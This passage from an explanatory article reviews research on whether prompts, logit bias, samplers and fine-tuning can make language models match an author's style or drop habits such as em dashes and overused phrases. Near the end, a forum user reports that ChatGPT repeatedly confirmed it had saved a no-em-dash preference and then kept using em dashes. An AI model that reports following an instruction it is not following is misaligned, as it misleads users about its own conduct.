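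Part of the problem may be that models write poor profiles. Kim and Jurgens generated 1.8 million texts from known combinations of 1,010 style instructions, such as "Use short, punchy words", and trained a decoder to recover the instructions from each text's style vector. When a model read the texts directly and described their style, its descriptions matched the true instructions less well than randomly chosen instructions did, although the random ones had the advantage of being in the right format.

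The decoder's directives also worked better on human writing. When Ministral 8B, a small open model, followed directives decoded from a person's text, its answers were about 26% closer to that text in style than when it was given the text itself to imitate. The same pattern held when Kim and Jurgens measured the distance with LUAR, which their decoder had not used. A better description can therefore bring a model closer to a person's style, at least for a small model answering forum questions. The comparison doesn't show whether the model's writing would come as close to the target as another person's does.

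### Is the signature "architecturally embedded"?

Sawant concludes that the model's authorship signal is "architecturally embedded, not contextually malleable". The results support only the much narrower claim that the prompts in this experiment did not remove the signatures of two models.

A network's architecture is its structure, including the number and type of its layers, but not the weights set during training. Reinhart and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3, which have the same architecture but different training, a kind of comparison Sawant didn't make. The two versions wrote very differently, so architecture can't be the main cause of a tuned model's default voice. PersonalBench also didn't include a model fine-tuned on an author's work. Including one would have tested whether changing the weights closes the gap.

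Sawant's second experiment is evidence that prompts can change the signature and that the weights don't fix it completely. It repeated the test with GLM-4 32B on ten bloggers, and LUAR similarity ranged from 0.417 to 0.576 depending on the method. That range of 0.16 is larger than the 0.13 difference in similarity between posts by the same blogger and posts by different ones. Still, none of the methods reached the score for a different blogger, and ten bloggers are too few for a precise estimate.

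The comparison with human writing is also not quite fair. Qwen wrote two or three paragraphs from a short summary, while the bloggers wrote whatever they liked. One of the original posts consisted largely of a poem by John Henry Newman, and Qwen couldn't have known which poem to quote. Sawant acknowledges that the difference in format may have widened the gap. Having people write posts from the same summaries would be a useful control. If their posts also scored below 0.626, some of what looks like Qwen's signature would come from the task.

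LUAR may also give low scores to all machine-written text because its training included none. In the earlier paper, Sawant replies that LUAR could distinguish between targets within Qwen's output, which it couldn't do if it detected only machine origin. But machine origin could still affect the score. In the example with four numbers, the imitations of A and B are distinguishable even though the component they share keeps both far from either blogger.

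Results for newer models vary more. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, each model received three Amazon reviews by one person and wrote a review of a different kind of product. The 100 reviewers were the most consistent writers among 2,144. The study used cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity), so lower numbers mean a closer match. Real reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.371 apart.

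Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.377, so its imitations were about as far from the target as another person's reviews. GPT-5.2 was further away at 0.449, and Gemini 3 Pro was closer at 0.300. Prompted text can therefore be as close to the target as another person's writing, or closer. The study had no condition without sample reviews, so we can't tell how much the samples helped.

Gemini's lead came mostly from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences that matched the samples exactly, compared with 58 matches between two sets of reviews by the same people. A prompt that prohibited copying only lowered the total to 690. A model can get a high authorship score by reusing someone's sentences rather than learning how they write.

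People do reuse their own phrases, though. On a measure of shared three-word phrases, the reviewers scored 0.33 against their own other reviews, while GPT-5.2 scored about 0.15 against the samples. The human comparison involved more text, which increases the chance of overlap, but favourite phrases are surely part of a personal style. Telling a model not to copy any phrases may therefore stop it from using some of the habits it is supposed to imitate.

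The prompt that prohibited copying also included instructions to match sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone. For most models, the prompt hardly changed the distance. It improved Claude Opus 4.5's distance from 0.385 to 0.370 but worsened that of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 0.447 to 0.532. Because the prompt added both style guidance and a ban on copying, their separate effects are unknown.

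### Where examples helped

Examples helped much more in a larger study with a different research question. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested six models on the writing of 400 ordinary people, in news articles, emails, blogs and Reddit posts. A model received a summary of a real text, with or without five other texts by the same author, and wrote a new version. The researchers then used classifiers trained on these people's real writing to identify the author.

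The table shows how often a classifier ranked the target author among the five most likely authors of text written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column gives the rate for the authors' real texts.

| Genre | No examples | Five examples | Real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 50 authors | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails, 150 authors | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Blogs, 100 authors | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |
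| Reddit posts, 100 authors | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in structured writing such as news and email but struggle with informal writing. The news result is weak evidence of imitation because Gemini scored 87.7% without seeing any of the journalist's work. It probably scored this high because journalists cover different subjects and the summary revealed the subject.

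The gain from adding examples is more informative, because the summary was the same in both conditions. Five examples closed the gap between a model with no examples and the real author by about three fifths for emails, a third for blogs and a quarter for Reddit posts. Part of the gain in emails could come from greetings and sign-offs, which are easy to copy.

A separate classifier predicted whether a generated text and the original on the same topic had the same author. When Gemini was given no writing examples, 93.9% of its news articles and 86.0% of its emails were matched to the original author, so the classifier must have relied heavily on content. It matched far fewer blogs, 10.4% without examples and 21.3% with them.

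These blogs came from the same collection that Sawant used when finding that five examples barely changed the LUAR score. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues' first classifier had to choose between authors, while LUAR measured how close the text was to its target. A text can be closer to its target than to any other author and still be far from all of them. In the example with four numbers, a classifier would correctly match the imitation of A with A, even though A is closer to B than to the imitation.

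Ten examples gave about the same results as two. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text made the imitation worse. For emails, the target was among the top five 69.3% of the time with random examples and 36.0% with same-topic examples, averaged over three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that similar texts show less of an author's range. Someone who wants help with an apology to a client may therefore do better to supply a mix of old emails than five previous apologies.

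Starting the text in the author's own words didn't help much either. Wang and colleagues gave the model the five examples plus up to 50 words from the beginning of the real text, then tested only its continuation. The result fell from 43.9% to 38.7% for blogs and rose only from 35.4% to 36.8% for Reddit posts. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so current models may use examples better.

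### Asking a model to keep the author's voice

A model can fail to imitate an author because it has too little information about them, but in revision it has the text it is supposed to preserve. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken memories. Each model revised every story under three prompts: one to improve it, one only to rewrite it, and one to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone". This produced 2,700 rewrites.

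Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style. When asked to improve the stories, all three models changed each feature in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31%, first-person pronouns by 9% and function words by 8%. Commas rose by 67% and a measure of vocabulary diversity by 53%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

Van Nuenen compared markers using Cohen's $d$, which divides the average change by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. The table gives the average size of the change across the 13 markers, ignoring its direction.

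| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve and preserve the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Asking models to preserve the voice reduced the average change by 32%, but 85% of the changes still went in the same direction. The choice of model mattered more than the instruction. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less when asked only to improve them than Claude or Gemini did when asked to preserve the voice.

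The user asked for some change, and a human editor would also have split run-on sentences. Van Nuenen had no human revisions for comparison, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares model revisions with human ones. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and then revised after expert feedback. Three smaller commercial models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku, revised the same drafts with the same feedback.

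When the students revised their essays, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. When the models made general revisions, pronouns fell by 40% to 60% and adjectives rose by 57% to 90%. Asking for minimal edits reduced these changes only slightly. Pronouns still fell by 31% to 56%, and adjectives rose by 40% to 87%.

Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could change the meaning. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so America might not be ready for them. In Claude Haiku's version, the drawbacks didn't outweigh the advantages, but the conclusion was still that America wasn't ready.

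People may accept these changes even when they notice them. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay, some with access to a chatbot. Compared with people who had no access, those who relied heavily on the chatbot said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced the increase in emotion words and longer words by about 55%, but reduced the loss of function words and first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. Preserving a feature is harder than omitting an embellishment because the model has to keep the author's wording wherever it would normally substitute its own. An instruction that makes the model rewrite less ambitiously may therefore reduce embellishment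 without restoring what the rewriting removes.

The pattern has several exceptions, which become clearer when van Nuenen's additional measures of storytelling are included.

| Feature | What models did when asked to improve | Reduction in the effect when asked to preserve the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract nouns | Added | 76% |
| Emotion words | Added | About 55% |
| Longer words | Added | About 55% |
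| Phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" | Added | 33% |
| Function words | Removed | 10–15% |
| First-person pronouns | Removed | 10–15% |
| Causal connectives, such as "because" | Removed | 17% |
| Clauses about actions and perceptions | Removed | 97% |
| Contractions | Removed | Nearly all |

The two best-protected features are ones that the models had been removing. With GPT-5.4 and Claude, contractions became slightly more common than in the originals. Vocabulary diversity, which the models had been adding, doesn't fit well either, because it still rose by 35% when the prompt asked the models to preserve the voice. Van Nuenen presents the asymmetry as a finding in his introduction and discussion, but calls it "one possible interpretation" where he reports the results for individual markers. The more cautious wording fits these exceptions better.

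Proportional measures also make additions hard to distinguish from removals. If a model adds three adjectives to a sentence and deletes nothing, function words become a smaller share of the text. Some of the apparent loss of function words could therefore come from additions.

Another explanation is that the instruction protects what a model associates with "voice". Contractions are an obvious sign of an informal voice, and the prompt mentioned emotional tone, but few people would think of the proportion of function words. This would explain the result for contractions, which the distinction between additions and removals doesn't. However, first-person pronouns are also an obvious part of a personal voice, and they were poorly protected. An experiment could test this explanation by naming the neglected features, for instance by telling the model to keep every "I" and "because". If these features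 then survived as well as contractions do, the problem would be that the original instruction was too vague.

Asking Claude to preserve the voice made the stories more like one another. Van Nuenen compared how much the stories differed on 58 features before and after revision. Claude reduced the variation in 78% of the features when asked to improve the stories and in 95% when also asked to preserve the voice. In one story, the narrator writes "I became worried" after seeing that a stranger online has taken the name "disgusting trash". Claude changed this to "Something inside me shifted" when asked to preserve the author's voice.

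## Experiments that suppress tokens directly

Logit bias avoids the main weakness of prompts because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. A strong enough bias will remove almost any token from a model's output. But the same tuned model still generates the replacement text, and most stylistic habits don't correspond to particular tokens. In two tests of heavy token bans, the models produced repetitive or incoherent text. A program that detects a whole unwanted phrase, then goes back and regenerates the text from there, did far better but was much slower.

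### How a bias changes the odds

Suppose a model reaches a clause break and gives an em dash a probability of 60%, a comma 25% and a full stop 15%. Adding a bias $b$ to the dash's logit multiplies its exponential by $e^b$, and softmax rescales all three probabilities so that they add up to one. If the dash's probability was $p$, it becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^b}{p\,e^b + (1-p)}$$

With a bias of −2, the numerator is about 0.081 and the denominator about 0.481.

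| Next token | No bias | Bias of −2 | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash | 60% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Comma | 25% | 52.0% | 62.5% |
| Full stop | 15% | 31.2% | 37.5% |

In every column, the comma is five thirds as likely as the full stop. The bias makes the dash rarer but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the alternatives, which come from the same training that made the dash common. When the bias suppresses a dash, the model has already written the first half of a sentence that was leading up to it, so it will usually continue with a comma, whereas a writer who dislikes dashes might have planned two sentences from the start.

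In principle, a bias can cancel the effect of tuning on a token. In the earlier example, tuning multiplied the odds of a dash by $e^{1.5}$, which raised its probability from 10% to 33%. A bias of −1.5 would return it to 10%. But real tuning probably raises the odds of a dash more in some contexts than in others, while the bias is the same everywhere. Any single bias would then be too weak in some sentences and too strong in others.

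Even a large negative bias can fail to suppress a token whose probability is close to 100%. A bias of −8 divides a token's odds by about 2,981, which lowers a probability of 60% to 0.05% but a probability of 99.99% only to 77%. Probabilities this high can occur when a model copies a name or a phrase from its prompt. A bias of −100 divides the odds by more than $10^{43}$, which in practice bans the token.

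### Words, fragments and habits

Removing a word is harder than removing a token, because the same word can correspond to several tokens. In a 2024 thread about GPT-4o Mini on OpenAI's forum, a developer, xiao.lu, needed to keep the word "online" out of summaries of customer service chats. The model's vocabulary has four tokens for the word: "online" and "Online", each with and without a space in front. With the two lower-case tokens banned, GPT-4o Mini wrote that the customer preferred an "онлайн" chat, Russian for "online".

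Banning all four tokens didn't help. The replacement was in Russian, Korean or another language. Adding an instruction to answer in English made no difference, and an instruction to reply only in the language of the conversation turned the whole summary into Spanish. The problem seems specific to GPT-4o Mini, since xiao.lu couldn't reproduce it in other versions of GPT-4o. But it shows that a ban can exclude tokens without requiring the replacement to be English.

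In the same discussion, another developer asked GPT-4o to say "Hello World" after banning the two tokens that make up the phrase. The model wrote "hello, world!" instead. When the developer banned those tokens too, the model wrote the phrase with capitals, extra spaces and asterisks, using tokens that weren't on the list. This is an extreme case, because the developer had asked for the same phrase that the bias was meant to prevent.

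A punctuation mark can have even more variants than a word. In *squash the em-dash*, Samuel Paech, who led the *Antislop* research, posted a list of 54 dash tokens for one version of GPT-4o under the name sam-paech. The list includes em dashes and en dashes with and without spaces, rows of several dashes, and dashes attached to quotation marks or line breaks. In 24 of the entries, the dash and the next word form a single token, such as "—and" or "—which". Banning only the plain em dash would leave all of these available.

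The list omits hyphens by design, so a model can still substitute a spaced hyphen. The accompanying script prompts the model for only one short sentence, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how well it works.

Such a list also has to be rebuilt when users move to a model with a different vocabulary, because token IDs depend on the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists February 2026 as the date for removing this version of GPT-4o from the API, the interface through which programs use the model.

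A ban can also block words it wasn't meant to. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" blocks "catatonic" and every other word that begins with that token. Banning "atonic" would block fewer words, but the model would already have written "cat" and would have to finish the word some other way.

Many stylistic habits aren't tied to a specific token. "It's not X, it's Y" uses some of the most common words in English, and banning "not" would remove most negation along with the construction. Grouping examples in threes or ending every answer with a summary is even harder to suppress with logit bias, because these habits don't depend on particular words.

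### Waiting for the whole phrase

The Antislop sampler deals with these problems by acting on a phrase only after the model has written all of it. To make the list of phrases it looks for, Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction from Reddit prompts, then divided the frequency of each word and phrase by its frequency in human writing. Gemma 3 12B used "unsettlingly" 3,833 times as often as people do and "shimmered" 2,882 times as often. Phrases about a heart hammering against ribs were 1,192 times as common as in human writing.

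Ratios like these can be huge for a word that people hardly ever use, so they don't measure how often a reader will see it. Some of the habits are frequent, though. One version of Mistral Small used phrases like "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts. Many are also common to most models. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the 67 models in a wider comparison. The lists are specific to fiction, so a company that wants better business emails would have to make its own.

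The sampler then works as follows:

1. The model writes as usual, while the program records each token and the probabilities of the main alternatives.
2. The program checks the text for every word, phrase and pattern on the list.
3. When it finds one, it deletes the text back to the token where the match began.
4. It multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a ban strength between 0 and 1.
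5. It discards any candidate whose probability is too small a fraction of the leading candidate's, which keeps out incoherent choices, and draws again.
6. If the same token comes up anyway, the program lets the phrase stand at that position, to avoid an endless loop.

Multiplying a probability by $10^{-10s}$ has the same effect as a logit bias of about $-23s$. The sampler therefore applies a form of logit bias, but only at a single position and only after the model has written the banned phrase. A ban on "catatonic" doesn't affect "category", because "category" doesn't match the banned word.

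A low ban strength still allows a banned word when the alternatives are much less likely. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model begins "The art of Tapestry". "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "Mural", has a probability of 0.0005. A ban strength of 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", below the 10% cutoff, so the model writes "Tapestry".

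The result depends heavily on the strength. At 0.4, the probability of "Tapestry" would fall to about 0.0001, and the essay would probably be about murals. Yet 0.4 was the best setting in the paper's experiments. It removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories, but left every phrase in place when the prompt asked for a story that used it exactly three times. Such a request presumably makes a phrase more probable than "Tapestry" is in the invented example.

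The sampler can also search for sentence patterns. To catch "not X, but Y" and similar constructions, the researchers wrote five regular expressions, which are formulas for matching text. One matches a negative such as "isn't" or "not just", then up to 100 characters, then punctuation followed by "it", "they" or "you", with many exceptions for acceptable sentences. Qwen3 4B, a small model that overused the construction, stopped producing it entirely. A model could still draw the same contrast in words that the expressions don't cover, such as "less a house than a tomb".

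### Thousands of patterns at once

Paech and colleagues tested four ways of suppressing 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 patterns in Gemma 3 12B, with 1,000 pieces of writing for each combination. Two of the methods, the sampler and token bans with a bias of −100, act while the model runs. The other two, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and the researchers' own Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), change the model's weights. DPO is a standard way to train a model to prefer one answer over another.

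The sampler suppressed every pattern and scored slightly higher for writing quality than the unchanged model. Token bans damaged the writing so much that the researchers call them unusable even at 2,000 patterns. At 8,000, the quality score fell from 67.8 to 28 out of 100, and the text was repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The table gives the results for the two training methods, with vocabulary diversity measured relative to the unchanged model.

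| Method | Patterns on the list | Reduction in patterns | Writing quality | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | None | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 74 |

Token bans failed in this experiment because a ban has to act on the first token of each phrase, before the model has written the rest. Banning "voice barely above a whisper" this way means banning "voice". With thousands of phrases on the list, the model loses a large part of its ordinary vocabulary. The experiment is strong evidence against using token bans for long lists of phrases, but it is little evidence about whether banning a few dozen tokens that contain only a dash would work.

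The comparison also lacks a condition in which the prompt lists the unwanted phrases. Paech and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that such instructions have limited effect and may backfire. Some newer models follow a ban on em dashes perfectly, so a prompt might have done quite well with a short list of phrases, though probably not with 8,000.

Language models supplied all the quality scores. GPT-5 rated spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged a separate set of long stories. Such judges should be good at detecting broken text, so the collapse in quality under token bans is believable. A one-point difference between the sampler and the unchanged model is harder to interpret, and the researchers suggest repeating the ratings with human raters.

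None of these scores measures whether the writing sounds human. When the researchers grouped models and human authors by their most overused words and phrases, the Gemma model trained with FTPO was the closest model to the human authors. But the training had targeted exactly those words and phrases, so the grouping can't show that the rest of the authorship signature changed. The researchers leave detection of AI-generated text to future work.

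A model can also replace one cliché with another. The training pipeline's settings file allows for further rounds to catch overused phrases that emerge once the first set is gone. The suppression scores count only phrases on the list, so a story could score 100% and still be full of new clichés.

The sampler also slows generation. With 1,000 patterns on the list, throughput was 69% lower than the unchanged model's, and with 8,000 it was 96% lower. A server that normally generates 1,000 tokens a second would generate about 310 with the shorter list and 40 with the longer one. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst-case figures. The version they timed checks for matches only after each chunk of text, which wastes work, and few people need to ban 8,000 patterns.

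### Turning the sampler's corrections into training

FTPO is designed to avoid this delay. Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example. If the model starts a story with "Once upon a time, Princess" and continues with "Elara", the example consists of the text up to that point, the rejected token "Elara", and several alternatives that also had a high probability, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Training then makes the alternatives more likely than the rejected token.

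For each alternative $c$, let $\Delta_c$ be its logit minus that of the rejected token. The main part of the training loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here $m$ is a margin, set to 2 by default. The weight $w_c$ is $(m - \Delta_c)/m$, limited to between 0 and 1. With the default margin, an alternative whose logit is below the rejected token's has a weight of 1, one that leads by 1 has a weight of 0.5, and one that leads by 2 or more has a weight of 0. Training on an alternative therefore stops once it is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely as "Elara". Two further penalties keep the logits near their original values. One lets the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives move somewhat, and the other discourages any change to the logits of the rest of the vocabulary.

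These limits were essential. With the margin effectively removed, training suppressed 98% of the listed patterns, but the quality score fell to 19.6 and the model repeated single words. With the normal settings, the logits of rejected tokens fell by 3.9 on average and those of the alternatives rose by 1.2. That changes the odds between them by a factor of about 170, which is comparable to a logit bias of −5, except that the effect depends on the context. The model learns to avoid "Elara" where it would have overused the name, without suppressing its tokens everywhere.

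DPO lacks the margin and the separate penalties, so it keeps pushing the logits apart. Paech and colleagues report that this lowers writing quality by 6 to 15 points, although the scores in their table show a drop of 5 to 13. A stronger constraint on DPO nearly eliminated this loss but reduced suppression to about 75%.

FTPO's headline claim is 90% suppression with almost no loss of quality, but suppression fell to 83% for the longest list and 66% for Llama 3.3 70B. That model was prone to repetition after this kind of training, so the researchers trained only its final layer. Still, for removing a known list of phrases, FTPO gave most of the sampler's benefit at normal speed. It requires access to the weights, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it.

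### A list of "AI words" on real articles

Much shorter lists can cause problems too. *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words*, by the software developer Schmalbach, describes a 2026 test of logit bias on eight complete AI-generated articles. DeepSeek V4 Flash edited each article twice with the same prompt, which told it to preserve every fact, name and qualification. One edit also had a bias of −8 on the tokens of words unusually common in AI writing.

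The original articles contained 264 of these watched words, and the versions edited with the bias contained 180, about a third fewer. Schmalbach doesn't give a count for the edits made without the bias, so some of the 84 words might have disappeared anyway, though probably not many. The edits without the bias kept 98.2% of the five-word sequences in the originals, and changing a single isolated word breaks five such sequences. If the articles averaged 1,500 words, that would amount to only about 43 changes across all eight. Even if every change removed a watched word, they would account for only about half of the reduction.

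It is less clear why 180 watched words survived a bias that divides their odds by nearly 3,000. The model may have been mostly copying, and so almost certain of each next word, but then a stronger bias should have removed many more words, and moving from −4 to −12 in another set of tests didn't consistently do that. Some words may have survived because they were produced from capitalised forms or fragments that weren't on the list. With so few articles, random variation could also hide a real effect.

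The bias changed more than the listed words. Articles edited with it kept only 89.6% of the original five-word sequences, since each replacement becomes part of the context for the words that follow. In one article, "That detail matters because" became the ungrammatical "That details why". Another lost the word "appears", which turned a cautious observation into a plain assertion. The bias applies to every listed word, whether the word is filler or shows how certain a claim is.

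Most of the edited articles were still usable. Three of the eight read better than the originals, four were no worse and one was worse. Schmalbach rejected every article whose meaning had changed or whose prose had got worse, which left six of the eight edited with the bias and seven of the eight edited without it. A difference of one article is no evidence that the bias generally makes edits worse, though the individual errors are real.

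With a bias of −100, every watched word disappeared, but the model repeated the same text until it reached the output limit. Something similar happened to Gemma under token bans, although this experiment used a different model and a much shorter list. A ban may leave the model with no good continuation, making repetition of an earlier passage one of its most likely options. Each repetition then makes further repetition more likely.

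Schmalbach also tried putting the words in a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't accept logit bias, edited five articles with an ordinary editing prompt and again with a list of 93 words to avoid. The list reduced watched words from 11 to 1. But two of the five articles edited with the list lost or changed information, while all five edited without it kept their meaning.

Five articles are far too few to establish a rate of damage, and a difference of two could easily be chance. The result also doesn't show that prompts work better than logit bias, because the models and the articles were different. GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary edits contained only about two watched words per article, compared with 33 in the texts that DeepSeek received. The result does suggest that the damage comes partly from the goal itself, because a model that has to avoid 93 ordinary words while preserving every claim will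 sometimes need one of them, whether the ban is applied through a prompt or through logit bias.

### Where logit bias still works

Logit bias is disappearing from the leading commercial models. OpenAI still documents it for the Chat Completions API but recommends the newer Responses API for new projects. According to Schmalbach, the Responses API has no such setting. He also tested nine OpenAI models through Chat Completions, from GPT-5.2 Chat to GPT-5.6 Luna, and all nine rejected the parameter.

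OpenAI's help article limits logit bias to "supported Chat Completions models" without listing them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini accepted it in the forum experiments, but OpenAI will shut down both, along with GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027. The recommended replacement for all three is GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI's official guidance doesn't establish whether any model in the GPT-6 family accepts logit bias. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove several related settings when a model reasons before answering, including temperature and the option to return token probabilities, but it doesn't mention logit bias. The version of the Antislop sampler that works with remote models needs token probabilities, so it can't run on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reason.

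Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud service, also describes logit bias in its general reference but does not support it for reasoning models.

Schmalbach notes that Anthropic's interface for Claude has no logit bias setting either. O_P asked for one in the Gemini API in a post on Google's developer forum, *We need a logit_bias parameter*, and someone replied promising to pass this on to the product team as a feature request.

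Logit bias is much more widely supported among models with published weights. On 29 July 2026, Schmalbach searched the catalogue of OpenRouter, which passes requests to models run by many companies, and found 115 entries listed as supporting it, including Kimi K3, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B. People who run a model on their own computers can use server software that accepts the setting, such as the program documented in OpenResponses API's *Create response endpoint*.

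However, a provider listed in the catalogue as supporting logit bias may not apply it. One provider of a Qwen model advertised support but rejected every request that used it. Another, running an open OpenAI model, accepted a bias of −100 and ignored it. Schmalbach therefore restricted requests to a single provider and checked that a complete ban removed the words before starting the experiment. Anyone who skips that check could conclude that logit bias has no effect on style when the provider never applied it.

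For its newest models, OpenAI instead recommends a prompt that tells the model to avoid "delve", "foster" and "leverage", stock endings such as "Bottom Line:", and contrasts of the form "X, not Y". Unlike a token ban, a prompt can prohibit constructions as well as words, but it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

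## What deployed products show

Companies that run chatbots often correct a model's style by adding rules to its system prompt. They publish some of these rules but rarely report how well they worked. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models learned to mention goblins while being trained under one persona prompt, and the habit spread to conversations without that prompt. A prompt might still have been able to stop it. ChatGPT also became better at leaving out em dashes around the time OpenAI released a new model, so the improvement may have come from training as well as prompting.

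### How the goblins spread

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase partly to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT lets users choose, which was available until March 2026.

The first clear sign came in November 2025, when OpenAI checked GPT-5.1's answers for verbal tics after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company wasn't especially alarmed at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting frequencies, so both words may still have been rare.

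The increase was larger after GPT-5.4, and it was concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Some of the difference could arise because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, but that is unlikely to explain a ratio of 78.

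In the personality's system prompt, OpenAI told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy" and to use language playfully. The passages OpenAI quotes don't mention creatures. To find out where the creatures came from, OpenAI compared answers the model had written during reward training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been around half. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were.

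This explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not in others. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 4%, the share of ordinary answers mentioning them might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04%.

OpenAI gave the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely in one context can make it more likely in others. If the reward formula described earlier applied to each prompt separately, the best possible model would have changed only its Nerdy answers.

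OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit from one model to the next:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain "goblin", so the model uses the word more often.
3. OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers as examples for later training.
4. A model trained on those examples uses the word more readily still.

Once an answer is in the training examples, its effect no longer depends on the reward that first favoured it. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and overuse of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. This is consistent with a feedback loop in which a model's answers become training examples, but OpenAI doesn't report training a version without those examples, so the original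 reward alone may have caused the increase.

### Two ways to remove a goblin

OpenAI removed the training reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training examples that contained them. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed goblins in its output while testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The company therefore also added a prohibition to the instructions that Codex gives the model.

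The rule banned mentions of six named creatures and "other animals or creatures" unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The general wording matters because a ban on goblins alone might have led the model to mention trolls more often. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* points out that the prompt contained the whole rule twice. The prompt also banned platitudes in which the model promises to do something good rather than something obviously bad.

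OpenAI gives no figure for how well the prohibition worked. Gizmodo describes chat logs from a Google employee, Barron Roth, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used "goblin" several times in one day, roughly where a person might say "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, confirmed that this was one reason for the rule. But Roth's agent ran on different software, so the logs show the habit OpenAI wanted to suppress, not the effect of the rule.

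The missing experiment would be easy to run, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with the lines about goblins removed. Anyone could give GPT-5.5 the same tasks with and without those lines. A useful test would need long, ordinary coding sessions, because a question about fantasy creatures makes goblins relevant and a one-line answer leaves little room for a metaphor.

There is some evidence that prompts affected the habit. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and OpenAI attributes the drop to the retirement. But removing a prompt that encouraged the habit is easier than overcoming it with a prohibition.

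In the goblin case, OpenAI found that a developer who trains one persona can accidentally change the model's default voice. This doesn't prove that training is stronger than prompting, because a model can show a stylistic habit nobody asked for and still drop it when told to, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with em dashes in Freeburg's experiment.

### ChatGPT and the em dash

Users who wanted ChatGPT to stop using em dashes had little success at first. In *ChatGPT's failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes giving the instruction several times. Each time, ChatGPT confirmed that it had understood and saved the preference, then kept using em dashes in the same conversation. The spoken language models in *Style Amnesia* failed in a similar way.

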